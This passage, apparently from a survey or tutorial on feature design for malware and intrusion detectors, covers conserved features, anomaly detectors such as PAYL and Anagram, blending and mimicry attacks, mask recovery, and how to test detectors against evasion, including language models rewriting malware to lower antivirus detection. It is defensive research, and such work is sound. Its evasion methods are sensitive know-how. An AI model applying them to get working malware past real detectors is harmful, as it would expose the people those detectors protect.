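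The other attack, MalGAN, trains one neural network to alter malware and a second to imitate the detector. Binary PDFRate could withstand EvadeML without retraining, and other detectors could because they had been retrained on real files. Most of these detectors had 0% robustness against MalGAN. All three detectors retrained with conserved features fixed had 100% robustness against it.

Tong and colleagues conclude that feature-space retraining may protect against a wider range of attacks, once it accounts for conserved features. EvadeML makes new files out of parts from a few benign PDFs, so a detector can learn to recognise its output without becoming generally robust. But the MalGAN test may have favoured detectors retrained in feature space, because MalGAN also changes feature vectors, just as the EvadeML test favoured detectors retrained on EvadeML. The results support testing with more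 than one kind of attack, but they don't show which kind of retraining would do better against an unfamiliar attack on real files.

### The Hidost model in 2025

*Analyzing PDFs like Binaries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a new detector and compares it with Chen and colleagues' robust neural network and with the Hidost model that Tong and colleagues had released, which was retrained with its seven conserved features fixed. The new detector uses a language model to represent each object in a PDF and a graph network to analyse how the objects refer to one another.

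The test used the Contagio collection, from which all three detectors' training data came, and about 45,000 newer PDFs. It also included a *reverse mimicry* attack, which inserts malicious code into a benign PDF instead of disguising a malicious one. Liu and colleagues checked these files in a sandbox. The table includes two versions of their detector, whose language models learned from different collections of PDFs:

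| Detector | False positives, Contagio | False positives, newer PDFs | Detection rate, newer PDFs | Detection rate, reverse mimicry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidost with conserved features | 4.96% | 12.59% | 97.3% | Over 50% |
| Chen and colleagues' network | 1.89% | 25.28% | 97.0% | Over 50% |
| New detector, Contagio only | 0.11% | 8.60% | 97.8% | 42% |
| New detector, both collections | 0.07% | 4.77% | 98.1% | 100% |

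Hidost's false positives are a serious problem. At the rate for newer files, an office that receives 1,000 harmless PDFs a day would get about 126 false alarms. Liu and colleagues measured an AUC of 99.84% for the same model on Contagio, but this figure did not reveal the weakness because AUC averages over all possible thresholds, while the false positive rate depends on the threshold in use.

The amount of altered malware in the training data may have contributed. In the SL2013 experiment, retraining with conserved features and then adding the mixed examples raised the number of malicious examples from 5,586 to 14,543, while benign examples stayed at 4,476. Retraining on EvadeML added at most 400, from 40 files over 10 rounds. Liu and colleagues offer another explanation for the errors on newer files. They say benign PDFs have changed faster than malicious ones. Their newer files include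 interactive forms, which may well use JavaScript legitimately.

The comparison is biased towards the best version of the new detector, because its language model was trained on unlabelled files from both collections, including the newer PDFs later used for testing. The version trained only on Contagio still produced fewer false alarms than Hidost, but it was worse against reverse mimicry.

Liu and colleagues also attacked Hidost in feature space by switching paths on and off. Hidost detected 94% of samples under an attack that followed the classifier's gradient and 71% under a genetic search. Chen and colleagues' network detected 0% and 81%, respectively. Since Liu and colleagues describe no rule against removing conserved paths, some of the successful evasions may correspond to files that no longer do any harm.

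### Getting around conserved features

An attacker can leave the exploit intact and still change what the extractor records. Liu and colleagues describe malware that writes the name /URI as /#55RI, where #55 is a code for the letter U. A PDF reader treats the two names as identical, but an extractor that does not decode them records an unfamiliar path. The same encoding could hide the conserved path /OpenAction/JS. The designer can prevent this by decoding names before extracting features.

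A malformed file can also cause the extractor to fail. Exploits often depend on file errors that a PDF reader tolerates but that can stop other programs from reading the file. Hidost reads PDFs with a program called Poppler, and a recent version of it failed on 632 of the roughly 65,000 files in Liu and colleagues' two collections. The extractor cannot compute conserved features for files it cannot read, so a detector needs a policy for them, such as sending them to a sandbox.

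It is harder to prevent an attacker from moving the exploit, as Chen and colleagues did in their attack on monotonic classifiers. /OpenAction/JS and /Names/JavaScript are both on the conserved list, but an attacker may need only one of them. The malware needs some way to start the script, so a designer could merge the known ways into one feature, like the equivalence classes for words. The merged feature would still miss an exploit that does not use JavaScript.

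### The need for a sandbox

Retraining SL2013 on EvadeML took about six days on two servers with only 40 malicious PDFs. Each round could require up to 48 × 20 × 40 = 38,400 sandbox runs. If each PDF had 100 objects, finding the conserved features by deleting and replacing objects would take at most 200 runs per file, or 8,000 in total. The retraining that follows took 220 rounds for SL2013, but it needs no sandbox.

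A sandbox can only identify the features malware needs if it can run the malware and recognise the result. EvadeML's developers chose its test set of 500 malicious PDFs from a collection of 10,980 because the sandbox detected those 500 reliably. Malware that stays inactive in a sandbox, or that exploits a program the sandbox doesn't have, would add nothing to the list of conserved features.

Chen and colleagues think sandbox checks take too much computation to run during training. Their method requires only that an altered PDF has valid syntax, so it also trains the detector to flag versions in which the exploit no longer works. They limit the size of the changes to avoid false positives, citing two earlier cases in which adversarial training raised the false positive rate to as high as 85% for PDFs and 67% for Android apps.

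Tong and colleagues' method should work for any PDF detector with yes-or-no features. They left open how to define conserved features when the features are real-valued, but thresholds offer a partial solution. An attacker may be able to reduce the number of scripts in a file from five to one, but not to zero, so "at least one script" can be a conserved feature even though the number of scripts is not.

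The method is harder to apply to other kinds of file. It needs a way to remove one part of an object without damaging the rest. Deleting a single frame can break a Flash file, so the deletion step might produce a long list of features that have nothing to do with the attack. With programs, the method may overestimate what an attacker has to keep. Deleting a function from a compiled program could stop it from running, but an author with the source code could replace the function and recompile the program. For spam, there is no automatic test of whether an altered message would still persuade its readers, so people would have to judge which words the spammer needs.

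## Choosing features for anomaly detectors

The detectors in the previous sections learned from labelled examples of malware or spam. A company that wants to protect a web server from entirely new attacks has no examples of them, so it may use an *anomaly detector*, which learns only from normal traffic and flags anything that differs too much from it. Researchers also call this approach one-class classification.

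Most of the selection methods described so far need malicious examples. Without them, a designer can't calculate whether a feature is more common in attacks, improves accuracy or records something that attacks depend on. The designer can still look for features that vary little in normal traffic and whose normal values are hard for an attacker to match. These goals often conflict, because the detailed features that are hardest to match also tend to vary most from one normal packet to the next.

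### Learning from normal traffic alone

PAYL, a detector from Columbia University, analyses the payload of each network packet, which is the data the packet carries. Its simplest version has 256 features, one for each possible byte value, and each feature records what share of the payload that byte makes up. During training, PAYL calculates the average φᵢ and the standard deviation σᵢ of each feature. It then scores a new payload z as

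score = Σᵢ |zᵢ − φᵢ| / (σᵢ + α)

and flags the payload if the score exceeds a threshold. The small constant α prevents division by zero.

This formula gives stable features more influence. Suppose the letter "e" makes up 6% of a normal payload on average, with a standard deviation of 2%, and the zero byte never occurs. With α = 0.001, a payload that is 8% "e" adds 0.02/0.021 = 0.95 to the score. A payload that is 2% zero bytes adds 0.02/0.001 = 20.

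Perdisci, Gu and Lee, in *Using an Ensemble of One-Class SVM Classifiers to Harden Payload-based Anomaly Detection* (2006), explain why an anomaly detector should consider words that never occur in its training documents, even though an ordinary text classifier would ignore them. If such a word occurs in every malicious document and no normal one, it is enough to classify documents perfectly. They therefore started with all 65,536 possible pairs of bytes, including pairs that never occurred in training.

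The researchers shortened this list by merging features instead of discarding them. A clustering algorithm sorted the pairs into between 10 and 160 groups, and they added up the frequencies within each group to make one new feature. The algorithm requires each pair's frequency in attacks, which the researchers assumed to be the same for all pairs. Under this assumption, only a pair's frequency in normal traffic affects which group it joins. Pairs that never occur in normal traffic should therefore end up together, in a feature that measures how much of a packet is unfamiliar.

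The designer also sets the threshold from normal data, by choosing what share of the training packets to reject. This share serves as an estimate of the false positive rate. When Perdisci and colleagues set PAYL to reject 0.1% of one day's traffic, it flagged 0.15% of the traffic over the next four days.

Other settings are harder to choose without attacks. In *A Model for Detecting Malware Adversarial Samples Based on Anomaly Detection Technology* (2022), Ma, Ding and Qian trained a neural network to compress and reconstruct 15,840 benign Windows programs, and flagged any program it reconstructed poorly. But they decided how many bytes of each program to use by comparing results on four sets of altered malware, so the feature representation did not come from benign files alone. With the best setting, the detector classified 77% to 81% of the test files correctly. A detector that flagged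 nothing would have classified 91% correctly, because ten in every eleven test files were benign.

### Blending in with normal traffic

In a *mimicry attack*, the attacker gives every modelled feature a normal value, so the attack differs from normal traffic only in unmodelled properties. For example, the simplest version of PAYL ignores byte order, so it gives the same score to a normal payload and any rearrangement of it. This is the problem of identical feature vectors again, except that the attacker doesn't need an exact match, because any payload whose features are close enough to the average will pass.

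Attackers already had tools that made every copy of an attack look different, which defeats detectors that search for a fixed signature. PAYL could still catch these copies because none of them looked like normal traffic. *Polymorphic Blending Attacks* (Fogla, Sharif and colleagues, 2006) showed that an attacker can make them resemble normal traffic. The attacker observes some traffic to the target and trains a copy of the detector's model. He then encodes the attack using bytes that are common in normal traffic and adds padding to bring the byte frequencies closer to normal.

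To match the normal frequencies exactly, the packet has to grow by a factor of at least

δ = the largest value, over all bytes, of (share of the encoded attack) / (share of normal traffic)

If one byte makes up 10% of the encoded attack and 4% of normal traffic, the attacker has to make the packet 2.5 times as long to match the normal frequency. An attacker who runs out of space can split the attack across several packets.

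Fogla and colleagues trained the anomaly detector PAYL on 14 days of web traffic, about 4.4 million packets, and let the attacker learn from the fifteenth day. The attacker's model stabilized after 8 to 40 packets, depending on packet length and the version of PAYL. Even when PAYL flagged 10% of normal packets, five 730-byte packets were enough to get the attack through.

A second version of PAYL models pairs of adjacent bytes, so it captures some information about their order. Fogla and colleagues proved that finding a simple substitution that produces only normal pairs is NP-complete. This difficulty gave little protection in practice, because a quick approximation produced packets normal enough to pass.

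The extra detail also made normal traffic look less uniform. These are the figures for packets of 1,460 bytes, where the attacks in the second column come from an older tool, CLET, which only adds padding:

| Features | Lowest score of a CLET attack | Threshold for 1% false positives | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single bytes | 355 | 82 | 4.3 |
| Pairs of bytes | 977 | 531 | 1.8 |

Modelling pairs raised the scores of attacks but raised those of normal packets even more, so the gap between them narrowed. Fogla and colleagues concluded that pairs were only marginally better at detecting attacks, and modelling them takes far more memory.

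### Combining several models

Fogla and colleagues suggested using several models with independent features, so that an attacker would have to match all or most of them at once. Perdisci, Gu and Lee tested this idea by training 11 one-class SVMs, each of which draws a boundary around the normal data in its own feature space. The first uses pairs of adjacent bytes, the second pairs with one byte between them, and so on up to a gap of 10. In "page", the adjacent pairs are "pa", "ag" and "ge", and the pairs with a gap of one are "pg" and "ae". The detector flags a packet if at least six of the 11 SVMs do.

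Pairs of bytes that are further apart from each other contain less information, but they are still useful because web traffic is so structured. With gaps of up to about 10, knowing one byte removed, on average, more than half of the uncertainty about the other.

The researchers trained on one day of web requests and tested on 18 attacks and on the next four days of requests, which contained 1.3 million packets. They counted an attack as detected if the detector flagged at least one of its packets.

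| Detector | False positive rate | Attacks detected |
|---|---|---|
| PAYL, single bytes | 0.15% | 17 |
| PAYL, single bytes | 4.02% | 18 |
| PAYL, pairs | 11.26% | 17 |
| 11 SVMs, 40 merged features each | 0.004% | 17 |
| 11 SVMs, 40 merged features each | 0.49% | 18 |

The attack missing from the rows with 17 is a blending attack. Catching it with the SVMs raised false alarms from about a dozen a day to about 1,600.

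This result doesn't show that combining models makes evasion harder, because the blending attack was designed to evade the pair version of PAYL, and the researchers did not build one to evade the 11 SVMs. A much simpler detector did better in the same test. When the researchers applied PAYL's scoring formula to adjacent pairs merged into 10 features, it caught all 18 attacks at a false positive rate of about 0.1%. Without merging, the same formula missed the blending attack even at a false positive rate of 11%. Merging probably helped because the total frequency of many rare pairs varies less than the frequency of each pair.

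Perdisci and colleagues think this single classifier would be easier to evade than the combination. That is plausible, since an attacker would have to match only 10 numbers, but they did not measure it. Different features also don't guarantee different errors. Combining 11 classifiers that used PAYL's formula gave worse results than the best of them alone.

Under majority voting, an attacker needs to evade only six of the 11 SVMs. If one vote were enough to flag a packet, the attacker would have to evade all 11, but there would be more false alarms. If each SVM wrongly flagged 0.1% of packets, independently of the others, together they would wrongly flag about 1.1%.

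### Recording longer sequences

Wang, Parekh and Stolfo, in *Anagram* (2006), took a different approach to the weaknesses of PAYL, which Wang and Stolfo had developed. Anagram records every distinct sequence of n bytes that occurs in normal traffic, without counting how often it occurs. The score of a new packet is the share of its sequences that are new:

score = number of new sequences / total number of sequences

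Suppose the normal traffic consists of the requests "page=home" and "page=help", and n is 5. The request "page=hole" contains five sequences, of which "e=hol" and "=hole" are new, so its score is 2/5 = 0.4. Its letters all appear in the normal traffic, so a detector that only checked for new bytes would find nothing unusual. But "hole" may be a new page on the site, in which case flagging the request would be a false alarm.

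Wang and colleagues compared this method with one that models how often each sequence occurs. They trained on 90 hours of traffic to a university web server and tested on the next 72 hours. The table shows the false positive rate at which each method detected all the attacks in the test:

| Length of sequence | Using frequencies | Using presence only |
|---|---|---|
| 3 bytes | 30.4% | 0.021% |
| 5 bytes | 0.089% | 0.006% |
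| 7 bytes | 0.308% | 0.009% |

Presence works better than frequency because the frequencies of long sequences are unreliable. There are more than a trillion possible five-byte sequences, and a third of the distinct ones in the training traffic occurred only once. The best length is a compromise. The detector learns the normal three-byte sequences quickly, but attacks contain many of them too. Seven-byte sequences are more distinctive, but they take longer to learn, so more harmless packets contain sequences the detector hasn't seen.

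A designer can use the rate of new sequences in normal traffic to decide when training is complete. At first almost every packet contains new sequences, but the rate later levels off. In these experiments, training for more than about four days brought little improvement.

Because Anagram records only whether a sequence appeared, a single malicious packet in the training data makes every sequence in that packet count as normal. Wang and colleagues therefore removed known attacks from the training traffic and gave Anagram a second list of sequences, taken from attack signatures and about 500 viruses, so it no longer learns from normal data alone.

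The test of Anagram against mimicry used the blending attack, padded with long web addresses from the target site. At least 15% to 20% of the sequences in the attack packets were still new to Anagram, and it detected every version, at a false positive rate of about 0.1% in the worst case.

Because the score is a share of a total, more padding would lower it further. Using a count instead would make long harmless packets score higher than short ones. At the extreme, an attacker could put one instruction in each packet and fill the rest with normal data. Wang and colleagues estimate that catching this would require flagging 10% to 25% of all packets.

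They suggest sending flagged packets to a closely monitored copy of the server instead of blocking them, so that a false alarm only causes a delay. They say that a copy that is 20% slower could handle about 10% of the traffic while adding 1% to the average response time, but their own formula gives 2%.

### Keeping the features secret

Anagram can also use a secret random mask to divide each packet into two interleaved parts, each made of chunks of at least 10 bytes. Anagram scores the parts separately and uses the higher score. An attacker can pad a packet until it looks normal as a whole, but doesn't know whether each part will look normal too.

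Every byte still counts towards one of the two scores. A simpler scheme, which hides the features themselves, shows what secrecy can achieve. Suppose a detector could monitor 20 features but secretly monitors 10 of them, chosen at random, and flags a packet if any of the 10 is abnormal. An attack matches 16 features and fails to match the other 4. It passes only if all 10 monitored features are among the 16, which has a probability of

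C(16, 10) / C(20, 10) = 8,008 / 184,756 ≈ 4.3%

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. If the attack fails to match only two features, its chance of passing rises to 24%, and with one it is 50%.

If the attacker knew which 10 features the detector monitored, he would need to match only those 10. A detector that monitored all 20 would catch every attack in this example, so keeping a secret subset makes sense only if monitoring all of them would take too much computation or cause too many false alarms.

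Secrecy also protects less when the attacker can try repeatedly. If he sends different versions of the attack, each with a random set of four unmatched features, he has a better than even chance of getting one through within 16 attempts. If he can tell whether the detector flags a packet, he can first find out which features it ignores by sending 20 harmless packets, each abnormal in a different feature, and seeing which ones pass.

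Anagram's mask has a similar weakness. *Randomized anagram revisited* describes an efficient way to recover the mask by sending chosen inputs for a short time. It also finds that an attacker who knows the mask can evade Anagram more easily than if there were no mask, possibly because the mask breaks up sequences. An attacker who knows where the chunks begin and end can place an unusual sequence across a boundary, so that neither chunk contains all of it. *Key-Recovery Attacks on KIDS, a Keyed Anomaly Detection System* (Tapiador, Orfila and colleagues, 2015) studies the same kind of attack on another detector that relies on a secret.

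A designer could change the mask often, so that what an attacker learns soon becomes useless. This should be practical with Anagram, because it uses the same trained model whatever the mask. Some masks cause more false alarms than others, especially with short sequences, so the designer should test each one on normal traffic first. Changing the mask doesn't stop an attacker from trying repeatedly until an attack gets through.

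### Which network features an attacker controls

Instead of hiding features, a designer can remove the ones that are easiest to exploit. McCarthy, Andriotis and colleagues tested this in *Feature Vulnerability and Robustness Assessment against Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks*, using CICIDS2017, a public dataset of labelled network traffic. Their detector was an ordinary two-class classifier trained to distinguish benign connections from DDoS attacks, which flood a server with traffic from many machines. The features summarise each connection, including its duration, packet sizes and the time between packets.

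They attacked the classifier with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which shifts all the features in the direction that increases the error. They then removed the feature that had moved furthest, retrained the classifier and repeated the process. Accuracy under attack rose from 58.6% to 78.6%, with no loss on unaltered traffic. The results varied a good deal between runs, with standard deviations of 15 points before removing features and 8 points after. Cutting the list to about 50 features cancelled the effect of the weakest attack. A stronger attack required cutting it to about 20, and the strongest still had an effect with 20 features.

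Part of this improvement may come simply from having fewer features, as with other attacks that shift every feature at once. The ranking is also questionable because standard FGSM moves every feature by the same amount. Differences between features may therefore reflect details such as their range limits more than how easily an attacker could change them.

McCarthy and colleagues did not restrict the attack to features that a real attacker controls, leaving this to future work. They point out that the destination address and port must stay the same for the traffic to reach its target, while packet length is easy to change. Counts and averages must also remain consistent with each other.

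In one experiment, researchers ranked features by importance and singled out the top 20 as a good compromise, with about 85% accuracy on unaltered traffic. Half of these describe things the client sets directly, such as the source port and the length of the packets it sends. Only a few, such as the size of the smallest packet the server sends back, depend mainly on the server.

Before simulating any attack, a designer could sort the features by who sets them. The attacker can choose the source port freely, but he can influence the server's replies only through his requests, and he can't reduce the total volume of a flood much without making it harmless. The designer can then limit the simulated attacker to realistic changes and remove the features that still let him evade detection. The same grouping can be used for an anomaly detector because it depends on how the network works and requires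 no examples of attacks.

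## Testing the finished detector

A detector can do well on ordinary test files and still be easy to evade, so a designer should attack it before relying on it. The designer first writes a description of the attacker, then simulates attacks of increasing budget on feature vectors, repeats them on real files, and finally tries changes that none of the candidate features record.

### Describing the attacker

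The attacker wants to get working malware past the whole system, which may include more than a classifier. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot paired a malware classifier with a drift detector, which picks out files that differ from the training data. In most of their tests, analysts inspect the 500 most unusual files, so an attack succeeds only if the classifier labels the malware benign and the drift detector does not rank it among those 500.

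The designer should test the detector against attackers with different levels of knowledge. In *REPLICANT*, the attacker saw only the detector's verdicts, could submit 20 versions of each malicious Android app, and first practised on a substitute classifier. Keeping the learning algorithm and features secret gave only modest protection. The attacker evaded detection with 96.6% of the apps when the substitute used the same algorithm and features as the target, and with 73.0% when the algorithm, features and training period all differed.

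Finally, the description lists which features the attacker can raise, which he can lower and which he can't change. Yang and colleagues assumed he could only raise features. For Windows programs, they allowed changes to just 17 of 2,381 features, because changing the others might break the file. For Android apps, they let him switch on any of 16,978 features. If the list omits a change that real attackers can make, the detector will look safer than it is.

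### Plotting detection against the budget

The designer next uses benign files held out from training to set the threshold for a fixed false positive rate, then measures the detection rate at several attack budgets. *DeepTrust* (Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà, 2025) describes a public competition for Android detectors that works this way. Entrants could flag at most 1% of 5,000 benign apps. The organisers then measured detection on 1,250 malicious apps, first with no feature changes and then with up to 25, 50 and 100. Separate tracks tested detectors on real modified apps and measured how detection declined over time.

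Here are some invented results for three detectors, all at a false positive rate of 1%:

| Feature changes | Detector A | Detector B | Detector C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96% | 91% | 93% |
| 5 | 70% | 86% | 80% |
| 10 | 35% | 78% | 62% |
| 20 | 8% | 55% | 75% |
| 50 | 0% | 12% | 88% |

Detector A is the best when nobody attacks it, but B is better once the attacker can make five changes. B still catches more than half of the malware after 20 changes. Whether that is good enough depends on how much work 20 changes take in practice.

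The figures for C at 20 and 50 changes are misleading. An attacker who can make that many changes can also stop at 10, so C's detection rate is at most 62% in both cases. A designer who looked only at the last row would have chosen C as the most secure.

Yang and colleagues observed this with a classifier combined with one of their drift detectors. When attacks already made large changes to the malware, even larger changes could make them less successful, because the malware no longer resembled anything in the training data. To avoid this mistake, the tester should count a sample as missed at a given budget if any attack within that budget evaded detection.

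### How a weak attack makes a defence look strong

When a simulated attack fails, the sample counts as detected, even if a better attack would have succeeded. The measured curve is therefore an upper limit on detection under the best possible attack, and if the simulated attack is weak, the limit can be far above the true rate.

Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, argue that this happened to several defences for Android. Most strong attacks follow the classifier's gradient and produce fractional changes. An app either requests a permission or doesn't, so testers have to round the results. Suppose an attack raises four features from 0 to 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Rounding to the nearest whole number returns all four to 0, which undoes the attack.

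Jafari and Shameli-Sendi instead rank the features by how far the attack moved them. They fully switch one feature at a time in that order, checking the classifier after each switch, and stop as soon as it labels the sample benign. They tested this rounding method on an existing attack by Carlini and Wagner, which looks for the smallest Euclidean change. The attack's success rate against a defence called PAD-SMA was 8.25% with the better of two older rounding methods and 36.82% with the new one. Its success rate against an undefended neural network rose from 49.45% to 100%. The classifiers were the same for the old and new methods, so the difference came entirely from rounding.

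Their own attack, σ-binary, also tries to keep the number of changed features low during the search. It can't use a plain count, because a count has no useful gradient, so it uses

Σᵢ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ)

where δᵢ is the change to feature i and σ is a small constant. With σ = 0.001, a change of 1 counts as 0.999, a change of 0.5 as 0.996 and a change of 0.01 as 0.09. One full change therefore costs much less than four changes of a quarter each, which pushes the search towards solutions that survive rounding.

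They tested eight neural networks on the MalScan collection of 23,196 apps, using the 10,000 most frequent DREBIN features after excluding some that attackers can easily change. The attacker had full knowledge. Four of the networks had a second detector that looked for altered samples, two had adversarial training, and PAD-SMA had both:

| Defence | False positive rate | Evaded with up to 10 changes | Up to 50 changes | Any number |
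|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1% | 94.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Second detector (four versions) | 4.3% to 10.6% | 91.2% to 97.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Training on one attack (AT-rFGSM) | 6.5% | 51.4% | 92.0% | 99.5% |
| Training on several attacks (AT-MaxMA) | 9.6% | 23.3% | 65.2% | 96.6% |
| Training and second detector (PAD-SMA) | 10.4% | 36.3% | 89.8% | 94.6% |

In an earlier evaluation, none of 15 gradient-based attacks on PAD-SMA succeeded more than 16.55% of the time, even with no limit on the number of changes. The new attack therefore lowered the share of malware that PAD-SMA caught from at least 83% to about 5%. Older attacks could produce most of this drop. When Jafari and Shameli-Sendi ran them with 10,000 steps each, settings tuned to each defence and the better rounding, one succeeded 79.9% of the time. The two evaluations may differ in other ways, but the earlier one clearly did not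 find the worst case.

A tester can also underestimate the danger by attacking only part of the system. When an attacker ignored PAD-SMA's second detector, every sample fooled the main classifier, but the second detector flagged all but 3.32% of them. When the attacker accounted for both, 94.56% got through.

DeepTrust, the winner of the Android competition, may have benefited from a similar gap. It passes an app through a sequence of networks and returns the score of only one. Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues say this makes the search for an evasion unpredictable. The attacker in the competition saw the final scores but did not know the networks that produced them. An attacker who knew the networks might do considerably better.

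The comparison between defences is less reliable than the drop for PAD-SMA. PAD-SMA and AT-MaxMA flagged about three times as many benign apps as the undefended network, which alone would make them harder to evade. Few users would accept a false positive rate of 10%. Which of the two is safer also depends on how many changes the attacker can make, since AT-MaxMA did better up to 50 changes and PAD-SMA did slightly better with no limit.

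Several checks can expose a weak attack:

1. Give the search more steps and more starting points until its success rate stops rising.
2. Compare it with random choices among the same permitted changes. In *REPLICANT*, random changes evaded detection 59.4% of the time, while two published attacks managed 61.5% and 56.6%. A defence that withstood only those two would have shown little.
3. Use an attack that played no part in training. Detectors trained against an older attack in *REPLICANT* missed 35.6% of malware altered by that attack and 62.4% of malware altered by a stronger one. Training against the stronger attack reduced these figures to 16.3% and 9.9%.
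4. Remove the budget. If the attacker can change every feature in both directions, he can copy a benign file's vector, so he should succeed every time. If he doesn't, the search is failing.

### From feature vectors to real files

An attack on feature vectors produces only a list of numbers, and the attacker still has to build a file that matches it. Researchers call this the *inverse feature-mapping problem*. The extractor that turns files into vectors can't be run in reverse. Many different files may share a vector, and some vectors match no working file.

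Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, formalized the problem. Let z be the original file, φ the extractor and x = φ(z) the file's vector. The attacker finds a change δ such that the classifier labels x + δ benign. He then edits the file with some transformation T and gets

φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η

where η contains the *side-effect features*, which change only because the edited file has to work. For example, suppose an app scores 1, the detector flags scores of zero or more, and the feature "displays a map" has a weight of −1.2. Switching on that feature lowers the score to −0.2, so the vector passes. But suppose the real map code also needs a location permission with a weight of 0.5. The real app then scores 0.3, and the detector flags it. Side effects can also help the attacker, if the map code brings other features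 that are typical of benign apps.

Pierazzi and colleagues list four things that a tester has to specify before attacking real files. The last column describes their own attack on Android malware:

| Constraint | What the tester specifies | In the Android attack |
|---|---|---|
| Available transformations | Which edits the attacker can make automatically | Adding code, never removing it |
| Preserved semantics | Tests that the altered file must pass to show that it still does the same thing | The added code never runs |
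| Plausibility | What would make the file look wrong to a person who inspects it | The added code comes from real benign apps |
| Robustness to preprocessing | Which automatic clean-up steps the changes must survive | Removing redundant code doesn't undo the attack |

They also prove two results about when such an attack exists. The first is that a real file can evade the classifier only if some permitted change to the feature vector does. So if a proof rules out evasion by every permitted change, as it does for additions against a monotonic classifier, no real file made with those changes can evade it either. A search that finds no evasion doesn't prove this, and the permitted changes have to include the side effects. The second result is that a feature-space evasion guarantees a real one if the attacker can make any permitted change to the vector without side effects. This is roughly true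 of images, where the attacker can set each pixel separately, but rarely of programs.

Pierazzi and colleagues tested their attack on about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018. Of the 5,952 malicious apps in the test set, the standard DREBIN classifier detected 5,330 and Sec-SVM, a version of DREBIN with capped weights, detected 4,108. Against both classifiers, the attack succeeded with every detected app that the editing software could process. Editing usually took less than 100 seconds per app.

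This result weakens the case for Sec-SVM, which rests on the number of features an attacker has to change. One piece of transplanted code can switch on many features at once, so the extra changes took little extra work. The evasive apps were also similar in size and other measures, whichever classifier they evaded. The horizontal axis of the curve should therefore show the number of edits, the attacker's time or the number of queries when the test uses real files.

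Researchers disagree about how much side effects hinder attackers. *PAD* (2023), the paper that introduced PAD-SMA, reports that side effects did not noticeably weaken attacks in preliminary experiments on a refined set of DREBIN features. They may matter more in network traffic, because packet counts, sizes and timings depend on one another. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) says that existing attacks on real traffic have not been shown to preserve malicious function. A tester should run every altered file, discard those that no longer do harm, and report how many attempts failed for this reason or because the editing software crashed.

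### Going outside the candidate list

Both kinds of test can miss an attacker who switches to something the extractor doesn't record. If a spammer replaces "money" with the unlisted word "funds", that counts as one change, the same as deleting "money", so the budget axis doesn't show how little the spammer loses by making the replacement. The designer therefore needs a separate test for such replacements.

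Testing can start from the audit of the candidate list. For each malicious effect, the tester takes malware that the detector catches, replaces the recorded method with one that has no feature, checks that the malware still works, and scores it again. People who did not help draw up the list should suggest the replacements, because those who did are likely to overlook the same methods again. The tester then calculates the share of altered samples that the detector misses for each effect. This test is worth running even after adversarial training, because *REPLICANT* found that the protection weakened as the attacker gained kinds of change that the training had not included.

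Language models that rewrite code are making some of these replacements easier. *LLMalMorph* (2025) measured how often antivirus engines detected ten malware samples before and after such rewriting. For five of the ten, every rewritten version had a lower detection rate than the original. The average rate fell from 72% to 41% for one sample and from 88% to 81% for another, but most versions of a third stayed close to the original rate. *SecRL-Prune* (2026) tested three samples. In one of them, 28 of 63 engines flagged the original, 12 flagged it after a model rewrote a single function, and 9 flagged it when a different model was used. The files were small, so one function could make up much of the program.

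These are small tests on antivirus engines, some of which look for known patterns in code, so the figures may not apply to a classifier with carefully chosen features. They also don't measure how much time or money the attacker saves. Even so, a designer should no longer assume that a feature is hard to change just because a programmer would need hours to rewrite the code. Features that record what a program does when it runs should resist evasion better than features that record how its author wrote it.

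### When to reopen the candidate list

A successful evasion doesn't always call for new features. The tester should extract the full feature representation of each evasive sample, including the discarded features, and compare it with those of benign files:

| What the comparison finds | What to do |
|---|---|
| The selected features still separate the sample from benign files | Retrain with altered samples |
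| Only discarded features separate it | Run feature selection again and restore them |
| No candidate feature separates it | Add a feature to the extractor |

The designer also has to distinguish evasion from the ordinary decay of a classifier's performance over time, which researchers call *concept drift*. *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Drift in ML-Based Android Malware Detection* (2025) cites an Android classifier whose F1 score fell from 0.99 to 0.76 within six months, and the monotonic classifiers for Windows programs also declined without retraining. To separate the two effects, the designer can score recent malware with and without the simulated attack. The drop on unaltered samples is decay, and any further drop comes from the attack. Pierazzi and colleagues avoided the problem by splitting their apps at random instead of by date.

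A decline in a detector's performance over time is, on its own, a weak reason to extend its feature list. In *Is It Overkill?*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues found that most of the decline in Android and Windows detectors came from changes in how often existing features occurred, while features that first appeared in new samples had little or no effect. In *Data Drift in Android Malware Detection*, Minnei, Eddoubi and colleagues trace the decline to particular groups of features, as new ones appear and old ones become unreliable. The system in *Fast & Furious* (2022) updates both the classifier and the feature extractor when it detects drift.

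Retraining on the existing list is a sensible first response because it takes less work and adds no features that need auditing. But the findings on drift are averages over all new malware, so they are weak evidence about an attacker who deliberately chooses a property the list doesn't measure. The designer should reconsider the list when evasive samples match benign files on every candidate feature, when a method evades the detector in the test outside the list, or when a new version of a file format or operating system makes another way to do harm possible.

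Test results also go out of date. The attack in *REPLICANT* succeeded 70.0% of the time on malware from the same year as the detectors' training data, 78.7% on malware from the following year, and 95.4% on malware from three years later. These figures count only malware that the detectors caught before the attacker altered it, so they exclude the unaltered malware that detectors miss as they age. A designer should therefore repeat the test on recent malware and after every change to the features or the classifier.
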